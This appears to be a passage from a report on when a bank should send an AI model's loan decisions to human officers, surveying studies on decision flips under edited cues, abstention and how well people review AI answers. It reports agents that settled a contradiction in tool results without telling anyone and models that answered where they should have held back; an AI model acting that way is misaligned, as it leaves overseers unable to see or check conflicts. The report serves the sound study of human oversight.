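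The trigger also misses errors. In the example, 40 stable files are decided wrongly and no officer sees them. A file will also look stable if its decision depends on a cue that nobody thought to edit.

Real data support the idea that flipped decisions are less reliable, though the difference may be too small to be useful. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models choose the better of two answers, then reversed the order. The original choices were right on 60–69% of the pairs where the model kept its choice and 47–51% of those where it flipped. If an error is four times as bad as a review and reviewers are always right, both groups fall below the 75% threshold, so the best policy would be to escalate everything. Treating flips separately would help with all four models only if an error were about 2 to 2.5 times as bad as a review, which puts the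 threshold between 51% and 60%.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) varied how questions were presented and found that some answers changed. Errors were 1.6, 2.8 or 5.4 times as common among these answers as among all answers, depending on the dataset.

Some flips have nothing to do with the cue. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when two AI judges were sent identical requests ten times, about 3–8% of the verdicts changed. The bank should therefore run each copy of a file several times before attributing a flip to the manager's note. However, a decision that changes between identical runs is probably close and may deserve a review anyway.

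### The nearest tests of this trigger

No published study appears to have tested this trigger from start to finish, by sending flipped cases to people and measuring the cost and accuracy of the final decisions. Counting escalated cases is not enough because, as *READY or Not* (2026) points out, the count doesn't show what happens to them afterwards.

The closest test is of when a model should decline to answer. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the names in a question and its evidence with invented ones, ask the model again, and translate the answer back. They do this three times and withhold the original answer unless at least two of the three new answers match it. In one example, a passage describes the footballer Gareth Bale as a winger for much of his career, and the question asks what position he played in his final season. The passage does not give the answer,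 but the model answered "winger." With invented names, it answered "winger" once and found no information twice, so the method withheld the answer.

The researchers also collected 200 unanswerable questions, choosing ones on which two other methods did badly. The model answered these questions consistently, and a separate check rated the evidence as sufficient. The name-swapping method withheld 71% of the answers, while the two other methods withheld 9% and 11%. The choice of questions makes that comparison unfair, but four methods that played no part in the selection withheld 18–31%, so the advantage is probably real. On two sets of ordinary questions, the name-swapping method withheld less than 3% of answers. But nobody reviewed the withheld questions, so the study does not show whether people would have handled them better.

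*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* uses edits to protected fields to choose cases for human review. On census data, the top-ranked 5% of decisions included 55% of the people whom the scoring system had harmed, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership. The ranking was bound to do well because the study uses the same edit to define harm: a person is harmed if their rejection flips when the protected fields change. The study also had no human reviewers, and the system it audited was not a language model.

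### Whether models hold back on their own

The bank needs a trigger because models often do not ask for help when the evidence conflicts. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from two sources, along with the option "Can't be answered." Most of the models still picked a side more than half the time, although they had too little information to settle the conflict. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at declining unanswerable questions.

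A model can also resolve a conflict without telling anyone. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* replaced an important search result with a misleading one partway through an agent's task. The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, but mostly without mentioning the contradiction. A person who read only the final answer would not know there was a conflict to check.

Extra evidence can make a model more willing to answer even when the evidence has no value. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline because nobody could know. They answered 6.5% of the time with only the question, 14.8% with two prices added, and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators. When the panel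 was for a different company, they answered 3.5% of the time.

A further experiment tested whether the content of the panel mattered. The models answered 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with one whose numbers were all false, and 24.5% with a shorter panel. Aggarwal describes this last condition as having no panel, but it did include a price, trading volume and one indicator, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding more numbers. The effect was concentrated in three Claude models. Under the main conditions, three models answered almost every time and four never answered, though one of those four mostly gave unreadable output.

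The 54.0% rate overstates how readily the models committed to an answer, because any probability counted as a commitment, even 51%. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Still, the models' probabilities were slightly less accurate than always answering 50% would have been. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.281, compared with 0.250.

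The stated probabilities would have given little warning of the change in behavior. Their average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points, while the share of questions answered rose by 48 points. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) also found a gap between models' confidence and their actions, which neither the models' ability nor their calibration fully explained.

When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question was answerable, the rate at which they answered with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The first instruction did not make the models more reluctant to answer questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also tests both behaviors, pairing tasks on which an agent should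 act with tasks on which it should hold back. Aggarwal reports that the best of 17 models got both tasks in a pair right 59.5% of the time.

Sending the share-price cases to a person would not have helped, since a person cannot predict share prices either. By the rule above, a reviewer who is wrong half the time is never worth paying for. The bank should escalate a file when an officer knows more than the model or can find out more, for example by phoning the applicant's employer.

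### How well people review

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI assistant that was right half the time. The assistant's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on these results, of how accurate the participants would be if the assistant were right 60% of the time, as the model was on the flipped loan files.

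| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy if the assistant is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 49% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 54% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 57% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 57% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, though the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers is small enough that it could be due to chance. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. That drop is harder to attribute to chance.

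In every row, the participants would have been less accurate than the assistant alone, but loan officers might not be. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer. The participants also had no special knowledge and could not search for themselves. The differences between rows are more informative than the overall accuracy, and they suggest that an officer should see the underlying records as well as the model's argument.

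Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied less on those. The officer might be similarly cautious if told that the model approves the file with one recommendation and refuses it with the other, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) proposes that an escalated case should come with an explanation of what is missing and what would change the decision, and giving the officer this information would also meet that condition.

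The cue that sways the model may also sway the officer, just as a single added detail changed the clinicians' diagnoses. The bank could therefore hide the manager's note until the officer has made a first decision.

Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on which cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, had 226 people classify 150 pictures of galaxies that a model had passed on. People whose pictures came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced set. The researchers suspect that a long run of the same answer made participants doubt their judgment. If the manager recommends nearly everyone, the flipped files could be unbalanced too, with mostly weak applicants whom the model approved because he recommended them.

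The officers' error rate on ordinary files therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they would stay below the 15% limit in the worked example. The bank could measure the rate directly by mixing past loans with known outcomes into the flipped files the officers review.
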